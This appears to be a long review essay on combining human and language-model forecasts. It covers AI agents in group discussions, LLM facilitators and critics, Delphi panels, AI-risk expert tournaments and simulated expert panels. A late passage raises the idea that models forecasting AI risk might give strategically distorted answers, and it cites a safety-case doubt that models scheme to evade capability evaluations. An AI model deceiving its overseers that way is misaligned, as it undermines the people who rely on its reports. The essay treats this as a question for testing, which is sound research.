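Software used each person's messages to place the group on a scale from −2 (one team wins by three or more runs) to +2 (the other team wins by that much), so nobody typed in a probability. The error was the distance between the group's position and the result on the same scale.

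| Task | Correct with Scout | Correct without Scout | Scout's effect on the error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team wins | 42 of 55 (76.4%) | 33 of 55 (60.0%) | −0.22 (−0.37 to −0.06) |
| Total runs above or below the bookmakers' figure | 21 of 51 (41.2%) | 22 of 49 (44.9%) | +0.11 (−0.20 to 0.42) |

Scout reduced the error in predicting winners by 25 percent (p = 0.006) but did not reliably change the error on run totals. Schumann and colleagues suggest that Scout helps only people who already have some skill at the task, since the fans did worse than chance on run totals even without it. That explanation is a guess based on two tasks. The difference between the tasks is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), and neither is the effect on winners when the researchers analyze both tasks together (p = 0.073).

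The betting odds are a reason to think that luck played a part. They implied an average chance of winning of 56.2 percent for the teams picked in Scout's rooms and 55.1 percent for those picked in the other rooms, so Scout did not help much by steering groups toward favorites. But casual fans with four minutes to talk beat the win rate implied by the odds by 20 percentage points, which is hard to credit entirely to skill. About three rooms with Scout predicted each game, so a single upset could add three correct picks to the record.

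The control rooms show what Scout added to a discussion, but no group read Scout's facts without discussing them. A sheet of statistics might have helped just as much. No model predicted the games alone, so a model asked directly might have given the best forecast. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, the company behind the chat platform and the agents.

### An AI that carries arguments between groups

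The same company has a system called Hyperchat, which splits a large group into small ones and uses language models to connect them. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans predict professional games over 12 weeks. The fans talked in subgroups of four or five, each with one AI agent. The agent picked out arguments from its subgroup and sent them to agents in other subgroups, which raised them in conversation there. The system chose arguments that the receiving subgroup had not yet heard and that most challenged its current opinion. This is an automated version of the small, separate groups that did well in the human experiments, except that it passes arguments between the subgroups.

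The fans had to predict which team would beat the spread, a handicap that bookmakers set to make both sides of the bet about equally likely to win. They were right on 31 of 50 games (62 percent). The p-value of 0.059 is one-sided, meaning that only results above 50 percent count as evidence against chance. A two-sided test gives about 0.12, and the 95 percent interval for the group's accuracy runs from roughly 47 to 75 percent. The researchers left out six other games on which the group was almost evenly split, but counting those as half right would lower its accuracy only to 61 percent.

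They also report 68 percent accuracy on the 38 games that remain after removing the quarter with the least conversation (p = 0.017). They take this as a sign that discussion improved the forecasts, but fans may write more about games they know more about. They use the 68 percent figure, rather than the 62 percent for all 50 games, in their comparison with the prediction market Polymarket, which was right on 54.8 percent of the games.

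Each fan made a private prediction before the discussion, and the 43 who took part most often were right 52 percent of the time on average. The group did better than 36 of them. A majority vote can beat most of the voters without any discussion, so this result doesn't show that the discussion helped. If 27 people made independent picks that were each right 52 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 58 percent of the time. Real fans' picks are not independent, so their majority would be right less often. Rosenberg and colleagues had the data to calculate how often, but they don't report it. They also had no groups that talked without the AI agents, and no model that predicted alone. Averaging, ordinary conversation, the agents' messages and luck could each account for some of the group's 62 percent accuracy. As in the baseball study, all but one of the researchers work for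 the company.

Two older studies of the technology did compare groups with people who had not talked. In Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, groups of 25 to 30 picked players for a fantasy football contest over 11 weeks. The groups beat 66 percent of the people who answered a survey individually, and the later basketball paper reports that they also beat the survey's most popular choices. This is some evidence that discussion improved on a plain vote, but it doesn't show that the AI links were responsible.

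In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), 241 people in 47 linked subgroups discussed how many gumballs were in a photographed jar. Their estimate was off by 12 percent, the average of a survey was off by about twice as much, and GPT-4 alone was off by 42 percent. But the study used only one jar, so one lucky estimate could have produced this result.

### A model on the team or on the panel

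Ming's pilot, in which teams of three answered Polymarket questions, is the only one of these forecasting studies that included people discussing forecasts without AI, people discussing them with AI, and models alone. People with a model did slightly better on average than people without one, but much worse than the models alone. The pilot scored each person's own forecast and never combined a team's forecasts, so it has neither a team score nor an average of forecasts made without discussion. The models answered whatever the team asked but did not revise forecasts of their own in response.

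The study also provides less evidence than its 77 scored participants would if they had forecast independently. Teammates answered the same ten questions after talking to one another, so their errors were probably similar. The number of teams, 26, is a better measure of the amount of evidence, and the nine people who reasoned back and forth with a model may have come from only a few teams.

A model can also join an expert panel. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two jobs in a Delphi-style process, answering the panel's questions as a separate respondent and summarizing the published evidence. They tested the process in three phases:

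1. Gemini answered the questions from six published expert consensus documents on subjects such as concussion and low back pain, using only evidence that had been public at the time. It reached the same conclusion on 95 percent of the items.
2. Six clinicians and Gemini separately rated 20 statements about chronic insomnia. They agreed on the direction of the answer 95 percent of the time, which is 19 statements out of 20.
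3. Panels of six senior experts rated 143 statements about endurance training and 159 about strength and mixed training, with Gemini as an additional respondent.

Both 95 percent figures measure agreement with experts. None of the statements was a forecast, and a model that repeated all of the experts' mistakes would have scored 100 percent. Gemini may also have seen the published conclusions in its training, and telling it to use older sources would not remove that knowledge. The third phase had only one round, so the experts could not respond to Gemini's answers in a second set of ratings. High agreement also limits how much a team can gain by combining forecasts, because averaging improves accuracy only where the members differ.

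*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) uses language models as all of its experts, so it provides no evidence about groups that include people.

| Study | Model's role | People discussing without AI | Model alone | No-discussion average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schumann and colleagues, baseball | Supplies facts | Yes | No | No |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, basketball | Carries arguments | No | No | Not reported |
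| Rosenberg and colleagues, fantasy football | Carries arguments | No | No | Yes |
| *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study*, gumballs | Carries arguments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ming, Polymarket questions | Answers the team | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speed and Metwally, health and training | Panelist and summarizer | No | Agreement only | No |

### Facilitators and critics

Larger and better-controlled experiments have tested models that run a discussion without knowing the answer. Most use a "hidden profile" task, in which the group can find the best option only if members share facts they hold separately. Unlike forecasts, these tasks have a correct answer that someone could work out from the facts, but they still test whether a model helps people pool information.

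In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose among candidates for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6 percent of the groups without a facilitator and 56.5 percent of those with one. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

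An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), found no such improvement. In it, 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as a facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts, and every member contributed something new in 61 percent of these groups, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups. But 23 percent of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of unaided groups and 30 percent of groups with a human facilitator, and chance could explain these differences in how often groups chose the best city.

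One likely reason for the conflict is how the researchers distributed the facts. In the hiring task, each member's information favored a different candidate, so the group had no shared favorite to overcome. In the city task, everyone's information favored the same wrong city. Counting the good and bad points mentioned in discussion would have led 63 percent of the groups with GPT-4o to the best city, so the groups often mentioned most of the necessary facts but gave them too little weight. Forecasters who have all read the same news are more like the groups in the city task. The newer model and the use of counterarguments could also explain why the hiring groups did better.

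The hiring result may also overstate what a facilitator would do for forecasts. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the facilitator made unanimous votes much more common. If two members already had the right answer and the model helped persuade the third, the group's result changed from incorrect to correct, whereas a median of three forecasts would barely have changed.

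*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to forecasting. Groups predicted whether real defendants would commit another crime within two years, an outcome the researchers already knew. Members first made private predictions, then saw a statistical model's prediction, discussed the case and revised their predictions. The majority decided the group's answer. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on a biased sample. It was right 66 percent of the time overall but only 48 percent of the time for Black defendants with few earlier crimes, so to predict well, a group needed to know when to overrule it.

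In some groups, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate. When it argued against the statistical model's prediction and replied to what people said, groups became better at following the prediction when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They improved mainly on ordinary cases, not on those that the statistical model's training had left it unprepared for. When GPT-3.5 argued against the group's majority instead, it had no significant effect. The people who debated the statistical model's prediction with GPT-3.5 performed best but gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. A team that relies on such ratings to choose its methods might therefore drop one that improves its decisions.

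### Choices about how to run the discussion

Chiang and colleagues, Córdova and colleagues and the basketball study all collected private estimates before discussion, but none compared the results with those of groups that skipped this step. The case for private estimates is still strong, because they protect people's first views from the model's influence and are needed to calculate the average forecast without discussion.

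No study of mixed groups seems to have varied when the group sees the model's forecast. Chiang and colleagues cite their earlier finding that groups rely on an AI's recommendation more than individuals do, which is a reason to show it late. Never showing it has a drawback when the model is the better forecaster. In Ming's pilot, people who would otherwise have copied the model's answers lost their advantage when it withheld them, and users rated that model only 1 or 2 out of 10. A team could avoid much of this problem by keeping the model's forecast out of the discussion but including it in the final average.

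Copies of one language model did better when they exchanged only their reasons than when they also exchanged probabilities. The baseball result is encouraging for sharing reasons alone, because Scout gave people facts but no forecast. But a direct test would need to compare Scout with a version that also gives a probability.

**Assigning a critic** is the choice with the most evidence from groups of people with an AI. So far, the evidence favors a critic that challenges the AI's prediction over one that challenges the majority. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator challenged early agreement, with good results, but it also summarized and prompted, so its counterarguments may not explain those results. A critic that always argues the other side is risky for forecasts in particular, because it objects just as often when the group is right as when it is wrong. People therefore have to judge the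 quality of its objections, and the experiments on persuasive models suggest that they often can't.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 groups, each made up of one junior and three senior members. In one condition, the junior member could privately send objections to an AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Junior members participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI only offered counterarguments of its own, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved. The study did not measure whether either method improved decisions.

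Simple pseudonyms have better support. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 187 human groups discuss a survival problem and elect a leader. Groups whose members appeared as "Bear" or "Cat" chose the most competent person more often than groups that could see names and gender. This matters for forecasting, where groups also have to decide whom to believe. The language models in that study only read the transcripts afterward. No one has tested hiding which member is the model, although people in earlier experiments moved further toward the same advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

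**Averaging first and revised forecasts.** A group that worries about herding can average its forecasts from before and after discussion. In the example about Chinese youth unemployment, the mean forecast of Ana, Ben, Carla and the model rose from 26.25 to 36.25 percent, so the average of the two is 31.25 percent. Its Brier score is 0.473, which is 0.0025 lower, and so better, than the average of the two forecasts' scores. This small improvement comes from the 10-point gap between the forecasts. Over many questions, averaging would beat both sets of forecasts only if they were almost equally accurate. None of these studies tested this method, but anyone who has recorded both sets can calculate the result afterward.

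### The missing experiment

A decisive test would need four forecasts on each question: one from people who discuss it among themselves, one from models alone, the no-discussion average of a mixed group, and that group's forecast after discussion. It could run as follows:

1. Every person and every model forecasts privately, on the same day, without seeing a market price or anyone else's number.
2. For each question, the organizers randomly assign people to discuss with other people, to discuss with people and models, or to reconsider alone. Models also get a second attempt alone.
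3. Everyone, including the models in the mixed groups, privately records a revised forecast.
4. The organizers combine the forecasts with a rule they chose in advance, which gives the model the same weight before and after discussion, and score them by both Brier score and log loss.

A comparison group of people who reconsider their forecasts alone shows how much of the gain comes from a second look. People in every condition should have the same access to search, or the gain credited to the model will include the benefit of facts that anyone could have looked up. The questions have to be about events whose outcomes are not yet known.

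The number of questions depends on how much the effect of discussion varies from one question to the next. For a paired comparison with 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent threshold:

Questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ gain)²

Schneider and Schramm's groups of different models improved their log loss by about 0.02 on average. This is a small gain, equivalent to assigning a probability of 61.2 percent instead of 60 percent to what actually happens. The standard deviation of the change across questions was 0.117 when the models shared the same information and 0.237 when they did not.

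| Gain in log loss | Questions needed, spread of 0.117 | Questions needed, spread of 0.237 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,070 | 4,410 |
| 0.02 | 270 | 1,100 |
| 0.04 | 70 | 280 |

Professional forecasters and bots answered the same 99 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. At that rate, a test with 270 questions would take almost three seasons, and one with 1,100 would take about eleven.

These figures may be too low for groups that include people, because both spreads come from models that discussed their forecasts only with other models. In the unemployment example, discussion changed the log loss of the four-member mean by 0.32 on a single question. If people often revise that much, the spread will be well above 0.117. Comparing a mixed group with a separate group of people adds variation, since some groups have better members. Questions about related events also provide less evidence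 than the same number of unrelated ones.

Having several groups answer each question reduces the variation that comes from differences between groups. If the spread is 0.237 and half of the variance comes from those differences, using four groups per question in each condition lowers the number of questions needed from 1,100 to about 690. More groups can't reduce the other half, which comes from the questions themselves, so a study with 30 questions would still be too small even with hundreds of participants.

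The baseball trial already had much of what a test of mixed groups needs, including random assignment, several rooms per game and outcomes within hours. It would also need private probabilities before and after each discussion, a model that makes and revises its own forecast, and many more games. Sports would supply enough questions within one season, but people and models may contribute different information to each other's forecasts of an election or a war, so a harder version of the test would use those questions, which take longer to resolve.

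## Expert panels on AI risk, with and without language models

Most forecasts of catastrophe from AI can't be tested like those above, because nobody will know the outcomes for decades. Panels that estimate these risks can still score their short-run forecasts, and both experts and superforecasters have made large errors in the ones about AI. No published AI-risk panel appears to have had people and models discuss an estimate together, so the effect of a hybrid team here can only be inferred from studies of its parts.

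### Four months of argument about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers rewarded accuracy, and also reasons that improved other people's forecasts. There were four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, then revised.
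3. The organizers put both kinds of participant in mixed teams, which discussed the questions and revised again.
4. Each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and arguments before its members gave their final answers.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

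The institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics spent eight weeks on it. The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 ended at 20 percent and the skeptics' at 0.12 percent, both little changed. The groups differed much less about the next few years, so exchanging facts about current AI could not have closed the gap.

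### How the short-run forecasts scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI progress.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
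| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average log loss on these four questions was 2.60 for the superforecasters and 1.55 for the experts. Both scores are poor, and the experts' is clearly better. But the four questions test nearly the same thing, since anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all of them.

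Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change forecast but not the trend forecast.

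The more accurate short-run forecasters did not agree about extinction, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. One reason may be that an extinction forecast has at least two parts: the chance that very powerful AI arrives, and the chance that it then kills everyone. Someone who puts the first at 38 percent by 2100 and the second at 1 percent gets a forecast of 0.38 percent. Someone who puts them at 60 and 5 percent gets 3 percent. Fast progress on benchmarks is evidence about the first part only. Even if it made the first person certain that such AI was coming, their extinction forecast would rise no higher than 1 percent.

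Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts by less. This is a reason to listen to experts about capabilities, but a weaker reason to listen to them about catastrophe, which also depends on what governments, companies and criminals do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI forecasting built them mostly on technical questions, and that their political and economic forecasts have been worse.

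### Panels that answer again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one wave, with questions on AI-driven research, technology companies' valuations and data center construction. Many such questions will resolve within years, so the panel will build up a track record that a single survey can't.

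LEAP also shows that a median forecast leaves out people's reasons. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many who gave early dates also argued that the milestone would mean little. One pointed out that with enough AI entries, one would eventually beat the score by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in that interpretation, but it is still necessary to read forecasters' written reasons to know whether they chose a date because they expect very capable AI or because they think the test is easy.

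Other panels produce rankings that can't be scored for accuracy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks on likelihood, severity and who is responsible. These ratings can help a government decide where to look first, but they don't show whether the experts' probabilities are right.

### Biorisk forecasts before and after a trial

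The most informative human panel forecast the result of a randomized trial, so its predictions could be checked. In the trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

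| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the groups were small, and none of the differences between them is statistically significant. More importantly, forecasters who had underestimated AI on benchmarks overestimated it in a laboratory. A panel that raised every AI forecast because "experts always underestimate AI" would have done even worse on this trial.

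The respondents also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent, and the range of answers narrowed notably.

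### When convergence is evidence of accuracy

Some of the narrowing could be arithmetic rather than a sign that the panel had got closer to the truth. Suppose everyone agreed that the trial made an outbreak about two thirds as likely as they had thought. Forecasts of 0.005 and 1 percent would become 0.0033 and 0.67 percent. The gap in percentage points would shrink by a third, but the higher forecast would still be 200 times the lower one. Evidence that everyone interprets in the same way shifts the forecasts without reducing the disagreement between them in relative terms.

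The ratio shrinks for a good reason if the people with high forecasts had relied on a belief that the trial contradicted, such as the belief that language models already helped novices a great deal. They would then have more to revise than the others. The ratio also shrinks if people move toward the median they have just seen, which adds no information about outbreaks. Parry and colleagues showed respondents the results and the other forecasts together, so we can't tell from their survey how much each contributed. Under the first explanation, the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately would probably have revised less, because they had the least to learn from it. But their median fell by a similar proportion, from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. With only 15 people, that may be chance.

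A better design would show the trial's results to the whole panel, and the other members' forecasts to only a random half. If the half that saw only the results converges nearly as much as the other, the results explain most of the convergence. Another check is to use two panels that never meet. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a study of simulated expert panels, compares two human panels that estimated the same five probabilities about AI-assisted malware. The panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points, so the members of either panel could have agreed completely with each other and still been far from the other panel.

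By the same reasoning, the two groups' failure to converge in 2022 isn't evidence against either one. It does mean that at least one of these well-informed groups was wrong by a large factor, and four months of discussion did not reveal which.

### Fifty experts made from one small model

Human panels are slow, so researchers have begun to simulate them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a single small model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate a panel of 50 experts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The simulated experts assigned a probability to each "defeater", a doubt that would undermine the safety case.

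Each of the 50 simulated experts had one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and gave a probability. The software then passed a summary of all the answers to the next round. It stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed least between rounds. These experts all had the same training and the same question, so a steady answer may only reflect the role or the randomness in the model's output, whereas in a human group it can be a sign of knowledge.

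Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 resolved Metaculus questions from after the model's training cutoff. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, even though the crowd had months of extra news. But the panel's forecasts were less extreme, so comparing Brier scores would be better than comparing calibration alone. The panel's members tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong (p = 0.053), a finding that deserves a follow-up.

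On the safety case, the panel's estimates for seven of the eight defeaters were between 62 and 73 percent. Repeating the procedure ten times changed the answers by only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage. This consistency is useful for auditing, but a panel can also make the same mistake every time.

The intended use requires far more precision than this. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95 percent confidence in a fragment of the argument with seven independent parts requires 99.3 percent confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At 97 percent for each part, confidence in the whole falls to 81 percent, and a check on 100 questions could not show that a panel can tell 97 percent from 99.3. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether any practical method can reach the required confidence. They also suggest that mixing human and simulated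 experts would improve the panel, but they did not test this.

### Model and human estimates of cyber risk

The most direct comparison so far comes from a project on AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the project needs expert judgment because no formula leads from an AI system's test scores to real-world harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine attack scenarios, each with the same structure:

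Expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these factors for one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters running the discussion. Five simulated experts, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated the same factors in a single round, because a second round had made little difference in early trials.

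The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of the other factors were often lower, by up to 70 percent. Because the factors are multiplied together, errors in the same direction compound. If a panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage are each half as large, its total is an eighth as large. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts', and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

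The simulated experts also agreed more with one another and gave narrower ranges. A narrow range can lower an estimate even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the project calculates the average as:

Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If damage could range from $0.5 million to $19.5 million and is most likely to be $1 million, the average is $4 million. Lowering the highest value to $3.5 million reduces the average to $1.33 million. Murray and colleagues think this sensitivity to the highest value helps explain the odd result that current AI appeared to reduce the damage from two kinds of attack. The simulated experts had also argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers.

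To test simulated panels against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz gave them the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity benchmarks and asked them to estimate the rate of an agent left out of the data. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, while averaging the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of this skill disappeared when the researchers hid the agents' names, so the models were using prior information about the agents and not only patterns in the numbers.

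This test is evidence of accuracy, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The panels answered these questions in one round, so the test doesn't show whether a simulated Delphi process helps. Published data also bear much more directly on an AI agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks than on the number of criminals who will adopt that agent. The panelists' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

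Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated panels with human ones on quantities with no known answer. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of the two malware panels, closer than those panels were to each other. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated panels were again close to the human ones on probabilities but not on counts. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the experts were the same nine whom Murray and colleagues had recruited, and Fritz worked on both papers. Opus 4.1 estimated more attackers and attacks than GPT-5.1 in the scenarios with the most capable AI. Sonnet 4.5, however, had mostly given lower estimates than the human experts, so a correction for model bias would depend on the model.

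The simulated experts' estimates of ransom payments were initially too low because four of the five panelists in each panel had multiplied two figures from the briefing, the typical payment ($550,000) and the share of victims who pay (30 percent). The models' written reasons made this cause easy to find, and after researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6 percent of the human median. But researchers who look for ambiguity only where a model disagrees with people, and then rerun the question, will tend to increase agreement whether or not the people were right.

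### Why the estimates are so hard to check

Even waiting until 2100 would barely help show which group's forecast was better. If humanity survives, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent forecast of extinction will have given survival a probability of 0.9962, and the experts' 3 percent forecast will have given it 0.97. The ratio is 1.027, which is almost no evidence for either. About 112 independent questions of this kind would have to resolve without a catastrophe before the record favored the lower forecast by 20 to 1. Extinction would favor the experts on log loss, but nobody would be left to calculate it. Other industries use near misses as a substitute for disasters, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 specialists, reports that near misses are poorly documented for AI.

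Conditional questions seem to offer a way around this, since a panel can say now what it would believe if AI reached a certain level of ability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. Their estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The panel expected these abilities no earlier than 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that models already had some of them.

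Parry and colleagues' panel, answering a similar question about 2028, still gave 0.3 percent. This doesn't contradict the conditional estimate of 1.5 percent, because the people and the wording differed and only some of the conditions had come true. But it does show how little a conditional estimate commits anyone to. A conditional forecast also differs from a forecast of what a policy would cause. Disasters might be more common in years when governments impose strict AI rules simply because frightening incidents lead to rules. Alexander describes an attempt by the institute to study this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. Researchers can then check both conditional and causal forecasts against a true answer, though only about a game.

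A new language model may have read the expert estimates that its forecast is supposed to test, because those from the 2022 tournament and from LEAP are public. Lorenz and Fritz avoided this problem in cybersecurity by using human studies published after their models' training data ended, but each new generation of models requires newer studies. Having read the estimates may affect a model's forecasts less than feared. On sea-level rise, the expert study was old enough for the models to have read, yet both models forecast about 65 millimeters from ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts forecast 120. Still, a model's agreement with a published panel is weak support for the panel's forecast.

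A larger simulated panel doesn't fix shared errors either. In the ransomware study, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 but the gap between models only fell to 4.4, so the convergence was mostly among personas on the same model. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread.

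A model that estimates AI risk is estimating the danger of systems much like itself, and Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could give strategically distorted answers. Of the eight defeaters, GPT-4o-mini's panel considered only one unlikely, at 19 percent, which was that models scheme and get around the training meant to reveal their abilities. This isn't evidence of a self-serving bias, because human experts might have said the same in early 2025 and Barrett and colleagues had no human panel to compare with, but the possibility should be tested. Questions about AI incidents that resolve within a year would show whether models forecast harm from AI less accurately than other harms, and whether they are more lenient about systems from their own developer. Employees of AI companies who sit on panels should be tested the same way. These questions would not catch a model that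 distorted only its answers about distant catastrophes.

### The case for including models

The best argument for including models is that without them there is often no estimate at all. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to provide up to 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario. Estimates for the other eight scenarios came only from models. A Delphi study typically takes three to four months, long enough for new AI systems to make its briefing obsolete, while researchers can rerun a simulated panel the same day. When Lorenz and Fritz added later observations to the ice-sheet briefing, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11 to 28 percent.

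In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that makes use of this speed. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes an ensemble of leading models that continually forecasts catastrophic risks. The institute notes that human estimates of these risks vary enormously. It cites a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, while LEAP's experts gave a 0.3 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The institute justifies the project partly by the models' near-parity with superforecasters, but that parity is on questions that resolve soon. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warned that even superforecasters' skill on short-term questions may not carry over to longer-term ones.

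Models can also do routine work that people skip. In the 2022 tournament, individuals would have done at least as well by extending the trend line, and a model can find the data and draw that line for every question. Software can check answers for consistency too. One of Murray and colleagues' experts gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts made similar mistakes, sometimes estimating less danger from a more capable AI. This evidence doesn't show that models are more consistent than people, but they can redo an answer at once when a check fails.

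### A procedure for a mixed panel

The table sets out a procedure that follows from these results and from the experiments on short-run forecasting. "Accuracy evidence" means that someone has scored the step, or a very similar one, against known answers. None of that evidence comes from long-run questions about AI.

| Step | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pair each long-run question with several related ones that resolve within two years | Inference only | Short-run accuracy had no clear link to long-run views in 2022 |
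| 2. Split long-run risks into conditional questions and check that the parts fit together | Inference only | Too few conditions have come true to score the answers |
| 3. Run a simulated panel on the draft questions to find ambiguous wording | Inference only | It worked for one question about ransoms |
| 4. Calculate a no-change forecast and a trend for every question with past data | Accuracy evidence | Individuals failed to beat either in the 2022 tournament |
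| 5. Have each person privately record an estimate, a range and reasons | Inference only | This keeps first estimates independent of the models |
| 6. Run models from several developers without showing them the people's numbers | Accuracy evidence | Models added more to existing forecasts they had not seen |
| 7. Let people exchange reasons through a facilitator, then revise privately | Accuracy evidence | Most groups improved in the Great Barrier Reef study |
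| 8. Add the models' reasons to that exchange, but not their probabilities | Inference only | Scout's facts helped pick baseball winners, but no one has tested this on probabilities |
| 9. Take the median of the people and of the models, then combine the two by a rule chosen in advance | Accuracy evidence | Medians and averages improved short-run forecasts |
| 10. Publish the human, model and combined estimates separately | Inference only | No outcome shows which to trust |
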